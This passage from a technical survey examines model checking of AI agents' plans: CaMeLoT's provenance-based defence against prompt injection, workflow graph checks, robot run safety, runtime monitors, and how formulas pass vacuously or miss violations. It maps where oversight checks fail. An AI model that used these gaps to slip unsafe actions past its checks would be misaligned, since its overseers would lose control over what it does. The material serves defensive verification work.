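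Ramani and colleagues tested the method on PlanBench, a benchmark of planning problems described in English, where the task was to decide whether a given plan is valid. They also asked the same language models to judge the plans without a checker. A case counts as undecided if the translation produced files with parsing errors. The other columns exclude those cases, and all figures are percentages.

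| Method | Undecided | Accuracy | Accepted plans that were valid | Valid plans that were accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, direct verdict | 0 | 99.59 | 99.65 | 99.65 |
| GPT-5 with NuSMV | 6.87 | 95.89 | 99.44 | 93.34 |
| GPT-4o, direct verdict | 0 | 80.37 | 97.00 | 67.99 |
| GPT-4o with NuSMV | 34.61 | 52.06 | 59.19 | 45.54 |

Checking with NuSMV made both GPT-5 and GPT-4o less accurate. GPT-5's accuracy with the checker drops to 89.3% if undecided plans count as errors, and the check took three times as long as a direct verdict. GPT-4o with the checker was right about half the time, even on the plans it could decide.

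The rates in the table imply that about nine in ten of GPT-5's mistakes with NuSMV were valid plans that failed the check, presumably because of a faulty translation. Such a mistake does less harm if someone reads the counterexample and notices the fault. But the main reason to check plans is to stop bad ones, and the checker didn't help with that. Of the plans it accepted, 0.56% were invalid, compared with 0.35% of those accepted by direct verdicts.

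Unlike a bare verdict, the check produces a model and a formula that an engineer can read, correct and run again. A failed check also produces an execution that shows where the plan went wrong. But Ramani and colleagues scored only the verdicts, "valid" or "invalid", so there is no evidence yet on whether these outputs help anyone find a mistake.

In some cases, the model GPT-5 wrote passed the check even though it didn't fully reflect the plan. The paper doesn't report how many. These cases are the most worrying because NuSMV's output looks the same as for a genuine pass. The abstract's claim that the generated files "can act as guarantees" is too strong, because NuSMV guarantees only that the model satisfies the formula, and GPT-5 wrote both.

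The results might differ on harder plans. PlanBench's descriptions give the preconditions and effects of the actions, and GPT-5 can evidently trace such plans without help. On plans too long for GPT-5 to judge reliably by itself, an exact checker might make up for the translation errors. Newer language models should translate better, but they should also judge plans better, so the gap between the two methods may not close. If a PDDL description of the problem already exists, VAL can check the plan without a language model having to translate anything.

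### Asking the user to confirm the rules

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) also uses a language model as translator, but it asks the user to review the translated rules before checking the plan. GPT-4 drafts a plan for an everyday task, such as a week's schedule or a dinner party. It also extracts rules from the user's request, fits them to LTL templates, and translates both the rules and the plan into PRISM's language. The system then presents each rule in plain English, and the user confirms it or asks for a new translation. If the model checker finds a violation, GPT-4 gets the list of broken rules and tries again, up to three attempts in total.

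The user also sets the strictness of each rule with a slider. A rule at 100% must hold. The system samples the rules set below 100%, so a given check may leave one out. One participant chose 70% for a hospital rule that nobody may travel without an escort. A plan that breaks this rule can still pass, and if the sampling left the rule out, the user presumably gets no warning.

Twelve people compared the full system with three reduced versions. They rated the full system above GPT-4 alone for performance (p = 0.0013), usefulness (p = 0.026) and satisfaction (p = 0.010), but ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly. Removing only the sliders significantly lowered the rating for usefulness (p = 0.047) but no other rating. Removing the step for confirming rules lowered the ratings for performance, usefulness and satisfaction (p between 0.001 and 0.009). In that version, five of the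 12 participants gave up after at most two attempts because the rules were wrong and they couldn't fix them.

The study measured what people thought of the plans, not how many were correct, so it can't show that the checker caught errors. Confirming a rule in English doesn't ensure that the formula matches it. One of the templates turns "There is a dinner party on Wednesday 6:00PM" into a requirement that a party happen at some point after that time, so a party on Saturday would satisfy it.

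### When ordinary code reads the plan

If the plan is already a program, ordinary code can do the translation. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes such a translator, built on top of CaMeL, a Google DeepMind system. CaMeL protects agents that use tools against prompt injection, meaning instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. One language model sees the user's request and writes the plan in a restricted form of Python. A second model processes untrusted material, such as emails, and has no access to tools.

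CaMeL checks each tool call just before it runs, using a record of where the call's arguments came from. A requirement such as "every ticket must eventually be closed" is hard to express as a check on one call at a time, so CaMeLoT checks the whole plan before any tool runs, using CTL formulas and the model checker nuXmv.

The translator parses the program and divides it into four kinds of region:

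- A tool call becomes a state, labelled with the tool and its arguments.
- An assignment is a computation that calls no tool.
- A conditional becomes a branching state, a state for each branch, and a state where the branches meet again.
- A loop becomes an entry, a body and an exit.

Restricted Python excludes arbitrary "while" loops and other constructs that would make the control flow hard to extract, so these four kinds are enough.

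Every variable carries a provenance label that records its source. The labels are ordered trusted < user < untrusted < second model. Text written directly in the plan is trusted, the output of an external tool is untrusted, and anything from the second language model gets the highest label. A value computed from several others takes the highest label among them.

Suppose a plan reads a channel's messages, has the second model extract Bob's address from them, and sends a message to that address. The address has the highest label, so the argument "recipient" counts as tainted, and the rule AG(send message → recipient trusted) fails at the third tool call. An argument counts as trusted only if its label is "trusted" and as tainted only if its label is one of the top two. A value labelled "user" is neither, so it would fail a rule that demands a trusted argument and pass a rule that forbids a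 tainted one.

The model gives each tool a history flag, which becomes true when the plan calls the tool and stays true afterwards. An ordering rule then becomes an invariant, such as AG(isolate → approval requested). The flag records only that the plan requested approval. In the paper's example of a safe plan, the isolation step follows the request but doesn't use the answer, so the plan isolates the machine even if approval is refused, unless the approval tool itself stops the run.

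With free choice, the model leaves out the conditions on branches and loops, so either branch of an "if" may happen, and a loop may repeat or end at any point. This makes the model an over-approximation, meaning that it contains every real behaviour and possibly some impossible ones. An "all paths" formula that holds in the model also holds for the real plan, provided the rest of the translation is right, but a failure may be a false alarm caused by an impossible behaviour.

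For example, a plan might request approval if the machine is important and then, in a separate "if" with the same condition, isolate it. No real run isolates the machine without a request, but the model contains a path that skips the first "if" and enters the second, so the check wrongly reports a violation. An EF formula can wrongly pass, because the only path that reaches the desired state may be one that can never happen.

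Loops also cause a problem for liveness. A loop over 20 emails ends after 20 rounds, but if the checker's model allows the loop to either repeat or exit after each round, one path repeats it forever, so AF done is false. Fairness conditions, like those used for the alternating bit protocol, would exclude that path. Nikolaou and colleagues don't mention any, and the safe plan in their liveness tests has no loop.

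When a plan violates a formula, CaMeLoT turns nuXmv's counterexample into a short description of the broken rule, the path that breaks it and the likely location of the error in the program. The planning model rewrites the plan, and the check runs again until the plan passes or the allowed number of repairs runs out. Nikolaou and colleagues argue that this saves money, because when a plan fails at run time, every tool call up to the failure has already been paid for. They don't report how often a repair succeeds.

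### CaMeLoT's first two experiments

The first experiment compared CaMeLoT with CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. CTL formulas could fully reproduce 22 of CaMeL's 28 security policies. The other six depend on facts that exist only at run time. The formulas covered all the banking and travel policies but only three of the seven messaging policies.

The researchers then ran 97 ordinary user tasks through both systems, with Claude Haiku 4.5 as the planner and no injected instructions. In 22 tasks the plan didn't do what the user wanted under either system. The other 75 divide as follows:

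| | CaMeL allows | CaMeL blocks |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeLoT allows | 42 | 9 |
| CaMeLoT blocks | 7 | 17 |

The systems agreed on 59 of the 75 plans (79%), compared with about 42 expected by chance given how often each system blocked plans. Most disagreements arose because CaMeL used run-time information, such as who is allowed to read a file. The seven plans that only CaMeLoT blocked are probably false alarms caused by cautious labelling. Six of them were office tasks, where CaMeLoT could only partly reproduce CaMeL's labels for 13 of the 14 tools that return data.

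CaMeLoT blocked 24 of the 75 plans, and every blocked plan was an attempt at a legitimate request. Nobody attacked the agents in this test, so it measures agreement rather than protection against attacks.

The second experiment used a security team's workflow. An agent reads an alert, investigates it, opens a ticket, requests approval, isolates the machine and resolves the ticket. The researchers wrote seven rules and, for each one, an unsafe version of the plan that breaks it:

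| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| Confirm the machine before isolating it | A[¬isolate U confirmed] |
| Request approval before a strong action | AG(strong action → approval requested) |
| Isolate the machine at some point | AF isolate |
| Resolve or escalate every ticket | AG(open ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)) |
| Don't isolate straight after the scan | AG(scan → AX ¬isolate) |
| Open a ticket before isolating, escalating or requesting approval | AG(any of these → ticket opened) |
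| Don't block an address taken from untrusted text | AG(block → ¬address tainted) |

CaMeLoT caught all seven unsafe versions, while a simplified CaMeL caught only the last. This was expected because the researchers chose rules that CaMeL can't express and built each version to break one of the formulas. CaMeLoT could have missed one only if the translation was faulty. The test shows that the pipeline works on a plan with eight tool calls and no branches, but not how many unsafe plans would get past it in ordinary use.

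In a second part, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote four bad plans in response to requests worded to produce them. CaMeLoT caught all four and CaMeL none. These plans are closer to real ones, but there are very few of them and they break the same rules. (A third experiment had a language model extract formulas from users' requests.)

Nikolaou and colleagues acknowledge that a linear logic would have been enough for their examples. CTL becomes useful for requirements that an action remain possible, such as AG(check transactions → EF change password).

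### Checking a workflow graph

Many developers arrange model calls, tools and human approvals in a fixed graph, and the language model only picks a branch at certain points. *Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) extracts this graph automatically from four common frameworks: LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google ADK.

Agentproof runs six checks on the graph's structure, several of which are standard CTL properties under other names. Every exit must be reachable (EF exit), and every reachable step must have a route to an exit (AG EF exit). An optional check requires every path to a sensitive tool to pass through a human step first (A[¬sensitive tool W human step]). The program tests this by removing the human steps from the graph and searching for a path that still reaches the tool.

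To check rules about the order of events, Agentproof combines the graph with a small automaton, much as LTL checkers do, and searches for a path to the automaton's "violated" state. Like CaMeLoT, it treats every branch as possible, so it can raise false alarms.

The researchers tested it on 18 workflows that they had written themselves, with some known faults included:

| Result | Workflows |
|---|---|
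| At least one structural defect, such as a step with no way out | 5 of 18 |
| No human approval step | 10 of 18 |

In one of the five, an email assistant drafted replies to normal-priority messages but had no connection from the draft to the sending step. A test run would reveal this only if it included a normal-priority message. The second figure needs more caution because the paper reports one clear false alarm and 75% precision for the approval check. This implies only three clear true findings and leaves six of the ten arguable. For instance, brainstorming may not need approval.

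Speed is not a concern, because the structural checks took 105 milliseconds on an artificial graph of 5,000 steps and the workflows in the test had only 5 to 12. The extraction may be a concern, since it found every step and connection in 27 test cases, but those cases used simplified stand-ins for real framework code. In LangGraph, it recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name, so it would classify a step called "manager sign-off" as a model call.

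A bigger problem is that some rules don't express what they are meant to. In Agentproof, "a → F b" fails only if a happens a second time before b. A workflow that drafts one email and never has it reviewed therefore satisfies "draft → F review", because there is no second draft. The rule meant to require approval for deployments, "deploy → F approve", puts the approval after the deployment. AG(deploy → approved), where "approved" is a flag recording that approval has already happened, would express the intended order.

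### Safe plans and unsafe runs

Even a correct check of a plan can't cover what the plan leaves out. *SENTINEL* (Zhan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates language models that control simulated household robots by checking both the plan and the resulting movements. The plan is a list of intermediate goals, such as "the pan is on the stove", and a program tests it against LTL rules. The movements come from running five action sequences, which the model produces for each task, in a simulator. The program combines these runs into a tree by merging their shared beginnings, then checks the tree against CTL formulas.

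The simulator supplies the labels, so no language model has to describe what happened. All the CTL rules use the quantifier A ("on all paths"), and for the patterns the researchers list, the tree should give the same verdicts as a separate LTL check of each run. The benefit is speed, as the tree took 0.82 seconds for 100 runs and the separate checks took 18 seconds.

The table gives the percentage of plans and runs that broke no rule, and the percentage that also reached the goal.

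| Model | Plan safe | Plan safe and successful | Run safe | Run safe and successful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89.9 | 86.9 | 67.3 | 51.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.9 | 87.7 | 55.0 | 41.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.2 | 84.6 | 26.9 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.5 | 76.3 | 30.7 | 15.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 96.5 | 88.8 | 34.9 | 15.0 |

DeepSeek V3.1 had the safest plans, but only about a third of its runs were safe. The two halves of the table come from different simulators and tasks, so the size of the drop isn't exact. One example shows how a safe plan can lead to an unsafe run. In 20 tasks, a robot had to move a lit candle while keeping it at least half a metre from anything flammable. The plan "Pick up the candle, put it on the shelf" breaks no rule, but the software that steers the robot didn't account for fire, so the robot carried the candle past towels. None of GPT-5's 100 runs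 on these tasks was both safe and successful.

Zhan and colleagues also compared their checker with Claude Opus 4.7 as a judge of the same kind of run. The judge labelled 95% of safe runs correctly but missed nearly 83% of unsafe ones, counting as misses those where it pointed to the wrong hazard. GPT-5 did much better on PlanBench, at 99.6%, probably because PlanBench states the relevant facts in the text, while a household task may not mention the hazard. In one case, a spoon was already in the microwave, and an agent with the judge's feedback failed to remove it in three attempts. With the checker's feedback, the agent removed it on the second attempt.

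Over the full test, feedback from the checker raised the share of safe runs by 10.8 percentage points, compared with 5.2 for the judge's feedback. Task success rose by about the same amount with either (11.3 and 12.3 points). The comparison somewhat favours the checker, because its formulas were used both to guide the agent and to score the result. The judge would have received no credit for noticing a real hazard that no formula covered.

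The researchers state that their method gives no formal guarantee because it checks only sampled runs. Five runs per task can easily miss a rare violation, just as five simulations of the near van can miss the jam.

### Checking while the agent runs

A check during the run uses the actual branch and tool outputs, so it avoids false alarms from impossible paths. However, it covers only the path the agent takes, and it must wait until the run ends to reject a plan for leaving out a required step. CaMeLoT can detect, before the agent opens a ticket, that the plan never closes it.

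Agentproof can also use its automata to monitor a workflow as it runs, and processing 1,000 events took 4 milliseconds. Monitoring ten random runs of each workflow missed one violation that checking the graph had found, because none of the runs took the offending path.

Rules about the past suit run-time checks best, because they are already either true or false when the decision is made. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) uses them to control teams of agents that exchange messages. For example, one agent tests a software change, another scans it for security problems, and a third decides whether to merge it. The third agent evaluates a formula, and the result determines which branch of the workflow runs next. A violation can block the merge or send the decision to a person, instead of only raising an alarm.

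The main operator is S ("since"). The formula p S q means that q held at some point in the past, or holds now, and p has held ever since. For the tests, the condition is

(status ≠ failed ∧ status ≠ pending) S (status = passed)

This means the tests passed and have not failed or restarted since. A second condition requires the result to be from the version proposed for merging, so that an old pass can't justify merging a changed version.

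The agents have no shared log, so each one has only its own history and the information that has reached it in messages, directly or through other agents. Every message therefore carries the latest values of the relevant formulas and counters that show how many of each agent's events the sender has information about. The receiver keeps whichever information is newer. Bollig proved that the value each agent computes matches the formula's definition, and checked the core of the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

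That definition covers only what the deciding agent could know at the time. Suppose the tests pass, a later test fails, and the message about the failure has not yet reached the deciding agent. The formula is still true, so the merge goes ahead. A monitor with a complete event log would have blocked it, but no agent in the team has one. To prevent the merge, the workflow would have to make the deciding agent wait until the testing agent confirms that it has finished.

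## Where do the formulas come from, and are they right?

A dispatcher may ask the paratransit explainer whether a passenger will arrive too late. An and colleagues give two CTL formulas for this question. The one in their introduction, AG(estimated time > allowed time), is true only if the passenger is late in every state of every future. The one in a later section, AG(estimated time ≤ requested time + allowance), is true only if the passenger is never late in any future.

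Neither formula is the negation of the other, so both can be false. Suppose a third van always takes 35 minutes, and "late" means an estimated arrival after minute 30:

| Van | AG late | AG not late | EF late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near van (22 or 41 minutes) | false | false | true |
| Far van (28 minutes) | false | true | false |
| Third van (35 minutes) | true | false | true |

A worried passenger wants to know whether lateness is possible, written EF late. EF late is the negation of "AG not late", so An and colleagues' second formula gives the right answer if the program reverses the verdict. Their first formula doesn't help, because it has the same value for the near van and the far van, although only the near van can be late.

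The template begins "is it expected that", which could also mean "is it likely that". In PCTL that would be P>0.5[F late], which is false for the near van because its risk of being late is only 10%. A model checker can evaluate any of these formulas, but a person has to decide which one the dispatcher means.

The basic facts inside a formula can be wrong too. The paper's main table describes the estimate as a travel time but compares it with a requested time of day. A program that followed the table literally would compare a 25-minute trip with minute 1,053 of the day (5:33 pm), so the rule would never fail.

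### Patterns for common requirements

Some requirements that are easy to state in English are awkward to write in logic. Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, in *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (1999), give the example that a lift may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the doors opening there. Their LTL formula for this has five nested "until" operators. They argued that most users don't need the full freedom of a logic and would do better with a catalogue of templates.

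To find out whether a short catalogue could be enough, they collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources and found that 92% fitted one of their patterns. They classified the specifications themselves, and some came from students on Dwyer's course, so the figure may be slightly too high. Their online catalogue, Specification Patterns, gives CTL forms for each pattern. The table shows four of them, each with a mistake that is easy to make.

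| Pattern | Meaning | CTL form | Common mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absence | p never happens | AG ¬p | ¬AG p, which only requires p to be false somewhere |
| Existence | p happens sooner or later | AF p | EF p, which holds if a single branch leads to p |
| Precedence | p happens only after s | A[¬p W s] | A[¬p U s], which also requires s to happen |
| Response | s follows every p | AG(p → AF s) | p → AF s, which covers only the first state |

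The template names don't prevent these mistakes. In CaMeLoT, the plan checker built on CaMeL, Nikolaou and colleagues call EF p "existence" and AF p "all-path existence". An engineer who knows Dwyer's catalogue could easily pick the weaker template by accident.

CaMeLoT's rule about confirming a machine before isolating it, A[¬isolate U confirmed], uses the strong "until", which requires that confirmation eventually happen. It therefore rejects a plan that investigates an alert, finds nothing wrong and closes the ticket without confirming or isolating any machine. With the weak "until" (W), the rule would accept this harmless plan and still reject isolation without confirmation.

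As Dwyer and colleagues point out, the response pattern doesn't match responses to triggers one to one. A plan that opens two tickets and then resolves only one satisfies CaMeLoT's rule for tickets, AG(open ticket → AF(resolve ∨ escalate)), because the "resolve" step follows both openings. To require that every ticket be resolved or escalated, the engineer would need separate propositions for each ticket.

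Many requirements cover only part of a run. Dwyer and colleagues call this part the scope, and two of their five scopes are easy to confuse. Suppose a van must not make a detour between pick-up and drop-off:

- Between: AG(pick-up ∧ ¬drop-off → A[(¬detour ∨ AG ¬drop-off) W drop-off])
- After–until: AG(pick-up ∧ ¬drop-off → A[¬detour W drop-off])

The "between" version applies only if a drop-off follows, so a van that never drops off its passenger can make any number of detours and still satisfy the rule. Under the "after–until" version, the first detour breaks the rule, which is surely what the passenger would want. Under either version, a van that never picks anyone up satisfies the rule.

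### Rules that pass because nothing happens

A plan that does nothing satisfies the rule AG(isolate → approved), because an implication is true whenever its left side is false and this plan never isolates a machine. Researchers call such a pass vacuous. According to *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010), the usual definition is that some part of the formula can be replaced with any other formula without changing the verdict.

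A checker doesn't have to try every replacement. For the right side of the implication, "false" is the hardest case, because if AG(isolate → false) holds, the rule holds with anything on the right. For the left side, the hardest case is "true". Two extra runs of the model checker are therefore enough for this rule:

| Plan | Original rule | Right side replaced by "false" | Left side replaced by "true" |
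|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | true | true | false |
| Get approval, then isolate | true | false | false |
| Isolate, with "approved" wrongly set to true from the start | true | false | true |

Only the second plan passes for the intended reason. The first never isolates a machine, and in the third a modelling error makes the approval rule impossible to break. When a replacement also passes, the program can report the stronger fact, such as "this plan never isolates a machine". In *Vacuum Cleaning CTL Formulae*, Purandare and Somenzi describe vacuity detection as a search for properties that still hold after being strengthened.

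Beer and colleagues, who checked hardware at IBM, reported that about 20% of formulas typically passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. Every vacuous pass pointed to a real problem in the design, the formula or the model of the environment. But Ben-David, Copty and colleagues later noted in *Vacuity in practice* that engineers don't regard every vacuous pass as a problem, and that some definitions of vacuity take a long time to check.

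For plans, the second view is probably closer to the truth. An organisation may have dozens of rules, and a plan to book a flight will vacuously satisfy the rules about isolating machines. CaMeLoT reduces the number of vacuous passes by checking only the rules whose tools or propositions appear in the plan or in the configuration for its domain. Selecting rules from the plan alone would drop the rule AF isolate for plans that never isolate anything, which are plans that violate it.

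Vacuity detection has become standard in commercial model checkers, according to *Bounded Loops* (2026), but the hand-written checks that guard most AI agents have no equivalent. For example, a check that accepts an agent's work when no test fails will also accept it when the test suite is empty.

Pairing each safety rule with a liveness rule prevents the do-nothing plan from passing. The approval rule can be paired with AF(isolate ∨ close as false alarm), which requires the agent to eventually do one or the other. This is better than AF isolate, which would force the agent to isolate a machine even after a false alarm. A vacuity check is still useful, because a plan that closes every alert as a false alarm satisfies both rules.

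Some formulas are vacuous in every model. AG(draft → AF(draft ∨ review)) doesn't require a review, though it appears to, because AF includes the present moment and the draft itself satisfies it. *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity* shows how to find such formulas before any plan exists, by testing whether a simpler formula is equivalent to the original. In this example, the simpler formula is "true".

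### Translating requirements by machine

Language models can turn English requirements into formulas, but the formulas can be wrong in several ways. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a translation system for LTL, separately measures whether the output is well formed, whether any run can satisfy it, whether it is non-trivial, and whether it means the same as a reference formula. A program can test the first three, but the fourth requires someone to have already written the right formula.

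*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that specification is the bottleneck for checking agents. Its main figure is that only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into PDDL, the planning language, have the right meaning on one benchmark. These numbers match two results in *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024), where GPT-4o scored 24.8% without special training and the open model Gemma 2 27B scored 34.2% after training on the task. A parser could read 96.1% of GPT-4o's translations, and 94.4% of them described a solvable problem, so most of its mistakes would have passed both tests.

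But the benchmark is weak evidence about temporal formulas, because each text describes only a starting state and a goal, with no rules about what happens in between. Many errors also occurred because the models declared types for objects in domains that don't use types. Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers ignored these declarations, so the low score doesn't mean the models misunderstood three quarters of the requests.

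*LTLGUARD* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) tested temporal formulas directly. It gave small open models 70 requirements and tried several aids, including describing the grammar of LTL in the prompt, blocking ungrammatical output, showing similar translated examples, and returning the parser's error messages. The figures are percentages.

| Setup | Qwen 14B: valid | Qwen 14B: right | Phi-3 4B: valid | Phi-3 4B: right |
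|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95.7 | 68.5 | 47.1 | 24.2 |
| Grammar described and enforced | 97.1 | 50.0 | 55.7 | 15.7 |
| Grammar enforced, with examples and error messages | 97.1 | 78.6 | 91.4 | 64.2 |
| All four aids | 98.5 | 74.2 | 92.8 | 35.7 |

Describing and enforcing the grammar led both models to produce more valid formulas but fewer correct ones. For Phi-3, adding the grammar description to the other three aids raised validity slightly but cut the share of correct formulas almost in half, so anyone who checked only whether the formulas parsed would have chosen the worse setup.

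The examples helped most, partly because some were near copies of the test questions. On a harder set of 36 requirements, Qwen got 75% right. With the overlapping examples removed, it got 50%, or 63.9% counting other plausible readings as correct. One ambiguous sentence, "Whenever a and b do not hold, c holds eventually," could apply when both a and b are false or when at least one is. Changing the stored example was enough to change the model's reading.

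Industrial documents are harder still to translate, because much of a requirement's meaning is outside the sentence that states it. *Automated LTL Specification Generation from Industrial Aerospace Requirements* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used 79 requirements for software that turns a satellite towards the sun. Experts could express 76 of them in LTL. When GPT-4o translated the requirements directly, it got 27 right.

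The researchers' own system first matches phrases to program variables, using a dictionary built from the project's interface tables. GPT-4o then rewrites each requirement in templated English, with fixed slots for the mode, condition, timing and action, and ordinary code turns the result into LTL. The system produced 67 correct formulas and 9 wrong ones, and it also produced formulas for the three statements that should have had none. The number of correct formulas fell to 53 without the dictionary and to 41 without the templates.

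A wrong formula can accept behavior that the requirement forbids. For example, one requirement is that a satellite must switch immediately to its star tracker if it loses its navigation signal for more than 12.8 seconds. A competing tool produced G((a ∧ b) → F c), which omits the 12.8-second threshold and replaces "immediately" with "eventually", so a satellite that switched a week later would still satisfy it.

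The better system isn't free of mistakes either. The condition that rotation stays slow for 44.8 seconds becomes "counter > 44.8" in the paper's text but "counter ≤ 44.8" in a figure. As with An and colleagues' lateness formulas, the two versions have opposite inequalities, and both are valid syntax.

### Choosing from templates

CaMeLoT uses templates more extensively. Its language model reads the user's request and picks from ten kinds of obligation, such as "b only after a" or "b must remain possible after a". Ordinary code rejects any unknown tool and writes the CTL formulas. Nikolaou and colleagues tested this in their third experiment, running Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark.

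For 85 of the 97 tasks, the extracted list of required actions matched the known solution exactly. The score covered only actions that change something, such as sending a message. It didn't cover their order, conditions or arguments, so "85 of 97" isn't the share of correct formulas. (Giving credit for actions that the request made conditional raises the count to 88.)

The researchers also asked four models to write CTL directly, with the same list of tools and propositions:

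| Method | Tasks with no invalid formula | Valid formulas |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano, direct | 12 of 97 | 182 of 655 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, direct | 79 of 97 | 574 of 612 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, direct | 96 of 97 | 493 of 494 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, direct | 94 of 97 | 551 of 554 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, templates | 97 of 97 | 182 of 182 |

Templates greatly helped the weakest model, which mostly invented names that weren't on the list. For Haiku, they prevented one invalid formula out of 494. This comparison tested only syntax and vocabulary, not whether templates also produce formulas with the right meaning more often. The aerospace study is better evidence for that.

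A final test did measure behaviour, using 20 cases that the researchers wrote, each with one good plan and one bad plan. The extracted formulas gave the right verdict on all 40 plans and matched handwritten formulas in every case. But five of the ten kinds of obligation had only one case each. The 20 cases also aren't a random sample of real requests, and even if they were, a perfect score would be compatible with an error rate of almost 14%.

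Templates can also lose part of a request. In one example, the user asks the agent to check recent transactions and to change the password if something looks suspicious. CaMeLoT extracts AG(check transactions → EF change password), which requires that changing the password remain possible after the check. Because the model of the plan leaves out the conditions on branches, a plan that changes the password only when *nothing* looks suspicious would pass.

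This template, AG(a → EF b), has no LTL equivalent, for the same reason as AG EF p: deleting the branch that changes the password can make the formula false, and deleting paths never does that to an LTL formula. Nikolaou and colleagues' remark that a linear logic would have been enough holds for their seven security rules, but not for the password formula or for six of the 20 test cases. Two of the six use this template, and the other four have the form EF a. (On a plan without branches, G(a → F b) gives the same verdict as the template.)

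The models in all these studies are small or well behind the best ones available in late 2026, so current systems probably have lower error rates. But even a better model will have to guess or ask what is meant when a sentence has two reasonable readings.

### Testing a formula

The simplest test is to write down a few short runs, decide which ones should pass, and evaluate the formula on them. Suppose the requirement is that every isolation needs prior approval, and "approve" is true only at the moment of approval. The table compares three candidate formulas:

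| Run | Wanted | A[¬isolate W approve] | A[¬isolate U approve] | AG(isolate → AF approve) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve, then isolate | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Isolate, then approve | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| Neither | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Approve once, then isolate two machines | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The first two runs show that the third formula has the order backwards. W and U give different results on the run where nothing happens. The last run shows that even the best candidate is too weak if each machine needs its own approval. A user who can't read CTL can still fill in the "wanted" column.

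A program can search for useful runs, which are those that satisfy one candidate formula and violate another. Andresel and colleagues describe an earlier tool, LLMon, that generates several readings of a requirement and shows the user runs on which they differ. A dispatcher can answer a question about an example much more easily than one about logic.

In *PAT-Agent* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the user describes a system and its properties and states whether each property should be valid or invalid for the model as a whole. If the model checker's result differs, a language model revises the system's model, up to five times. But the mistake may be in the formula, and the repairs would then change a correct model to fit a wrong formula, so the user should read the formula before the repairs begin.

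Another option is to translate the formula back into English, but a language model that has seen the original requirement may repeat it, including the parts that the formula leaves out. Fixed code is safer because it always produces the same sentence from the same formula. The aerospace system has a similar advantage because engineers can correct the templated English, and fixed rules convert exactly what they approved.

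Translating the same requirement several times gives weaker evidence. *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic* (2026) had six models translate 15 requirements five times each and measured how often the answers agreed. Disagreement is a useful warning, although this study also counted equivalent formulas as different if their structure differed. Agreement is less informative because a model can repeat the same mistake. In *LTLGUARD*'s tests, Qwen alone translated three sentences of the form "every message is eventually delivered" as GF delivered, which requires deliveries to keep happening forever, even if nobody sends a message.

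A solver can also test whether a set of formulas is consistent, meaning that at least one run satisfies all of them. Andresel and colleagues tested three requirements, and the solver found that they conflict: every request must be granted, requests will not be granted, and some request will be made (F request). When they reworded the second requirement as "no request shall be granted", the model translated it as G ¬request, which forbids requests altogether. The solver still reported a conflict, and the mistranslation was visible because the conflict was between G ¬request and F request.

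This result depended on the third requirement. Without it, a run with no requests satisfies the other two formulas, whether the translation is right or wrong. A consistency check, like a safety rule, can pass because nothing happens. It can also miss a conflict when the formulas are joined incorrectly. For two other wordings of the second requirement, the model translated each sentence correctly but joined the formulas with "or" instead of "and", so a run had to satisfy only one of them.

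## What does a passed check guarantee?

If an "all paths" formula passes the check, it will hold whatever happens, provided that the model contains every behaviour that can occur, the model's labels are right, and the checker is sound, meaning that it never passes a formula that is false of the model. The check doesn't test any of these conditions, and it can't show whether the formula expresses what its author meant.

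### Models with extra behaviours

A passed check can guarantee properties of the real system even if the model doesn't match it exactly, as long as the model simulates the system. This means that every real step has a counterpart in the model, between corresponding states with the same labels. *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) states as a lemma that every ACTL* formula true of such a model is also true of the system. ACTL* is the part of CTL* that uses only the path quantifier A and allows "not" only in front of atomic propositions. The lemma holds because each real path has a copy in the model, and a passed check covers all the model's paths.

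Because of this lemma, a pass from CaMeLoT, the checker for agents' plans written as code, is reliable for an "all paths" formula even though the checker's model includes impossible paths. Those paths can still cause false alarms, and they make a pass doubtful for "some path" formulas. AG EF p contains both quantifiers, so neither a pass nor a failure on the model guarantees the same result for the plan itself.

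When a check leaves out some behaviours, any violation it finds is real, but a pass for an "all paths" formula is inconclusive. *Some approximations in Model Checking and Testing* (2013) gives bounded model checking as an example, and checking a partial search tree is another.

Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues (2000), in *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, showed how a program can remove false alarms automatically:

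1. Build a coarse model that contains every real behaviour.
2. Check the formula. If it passes, it is true of the real system.
3. If it fails, test whether the original system can follow the counterexample. If so, report it.
4. If not, split the states that the model had merged, so that this path disappears, and go back to step 2.

A refinement that adds "important" to the state would remove the false alarm for the plan that tests twice whether a machine is important, once before requesting approval and once before isolating it. The real program could skip the request and still isolate the machine only if "important" were false at the first test and true at the second, but nothing changes it in between. Once the state includes "important", that false path disappears and AG(isolate → approval requested) passes.

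Nikolaou and colleagues compare CaMeLoT's repair loop to this method, but refinement corrects the model of the program rather than the program itself. CaMeLoT has a language model rewrite the plan, and the paper describes no test of whether the counterexample can happen, so a false alarm could make it change a plan that was already safe.

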